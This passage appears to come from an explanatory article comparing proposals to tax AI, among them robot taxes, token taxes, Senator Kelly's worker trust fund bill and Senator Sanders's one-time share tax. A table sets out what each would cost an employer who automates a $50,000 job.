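Most current proposals would not charge employers for replacing people. In Ramzanali's list of 34 ways to tax AI, only four are automation taxes that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. The other 30 would tax things like data centres, chips, personal data, AI companies and wealth.

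Several bills mainly aim to share the profits from AI. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would require the companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a trust fund for workers (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes the plan as a way to use tech profits to address job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. A one-time transfer of shares would not make it more expensive for an employer to automate another job.

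The table compares proposals for the same $50,000 job, which AI does for $15,000 a year. It assumes that AI suppliers pass on the whole tax. The 10 percent rate comes from Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, who said his company was willing to pay that much on its token use.

| Proposal | What the government taxes | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective tax for lost demand | Each automated task | $15,000 a year |
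| Gates, 2017 | Each robot that replaces a worker | About $12,750 a year |
| New York robot tax act | Each worker replaced by technology | Perhaps $5,000, once |
| Weinberg's offer | Spending on tokens | $1,500 a year |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | AI revenue or the value of tokens | $450 a year at the lowest rates |
| *Position* | Tokens that consumers buy | 0 |
| Sanders's share tax | Shares in three AI companies | 0 |

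The tax in the New York bill has almost the same form as a per-unit tax, but it is too small to have the same effect and is easy to avoid. A tax at Weinberg's rate or under the bill in Congress would be easier to collect, but a 90 percent fall in AI prices would cut it to $150 or $45, respectively.

Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before lawmakers had settled more basic questions, starting with what they want to achieve. Patel and Aparna Mathur followed up in October 2026 with a Brookings assessment of the AI taxes under discussion. The choice of tax depends on the aim. If a government wants money for displaced workers, it matters little that a 3 percent tax on AI revenue barely slows automation, and this may even be an advantage. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, argue that taxing the unusually high profits of the digital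 economy would be better than any tax aimed at AI.

If the aim is to keep people in their jobs, cutting payroll tax is probably better than taxing employers' spending on AI. The size of the cut does not depend on the price of AI, and the tax authority needs only the wage records it already has. But the government would have to make up the lost revenue elsewhere, and the cut would also go to employers who never intended to automate.
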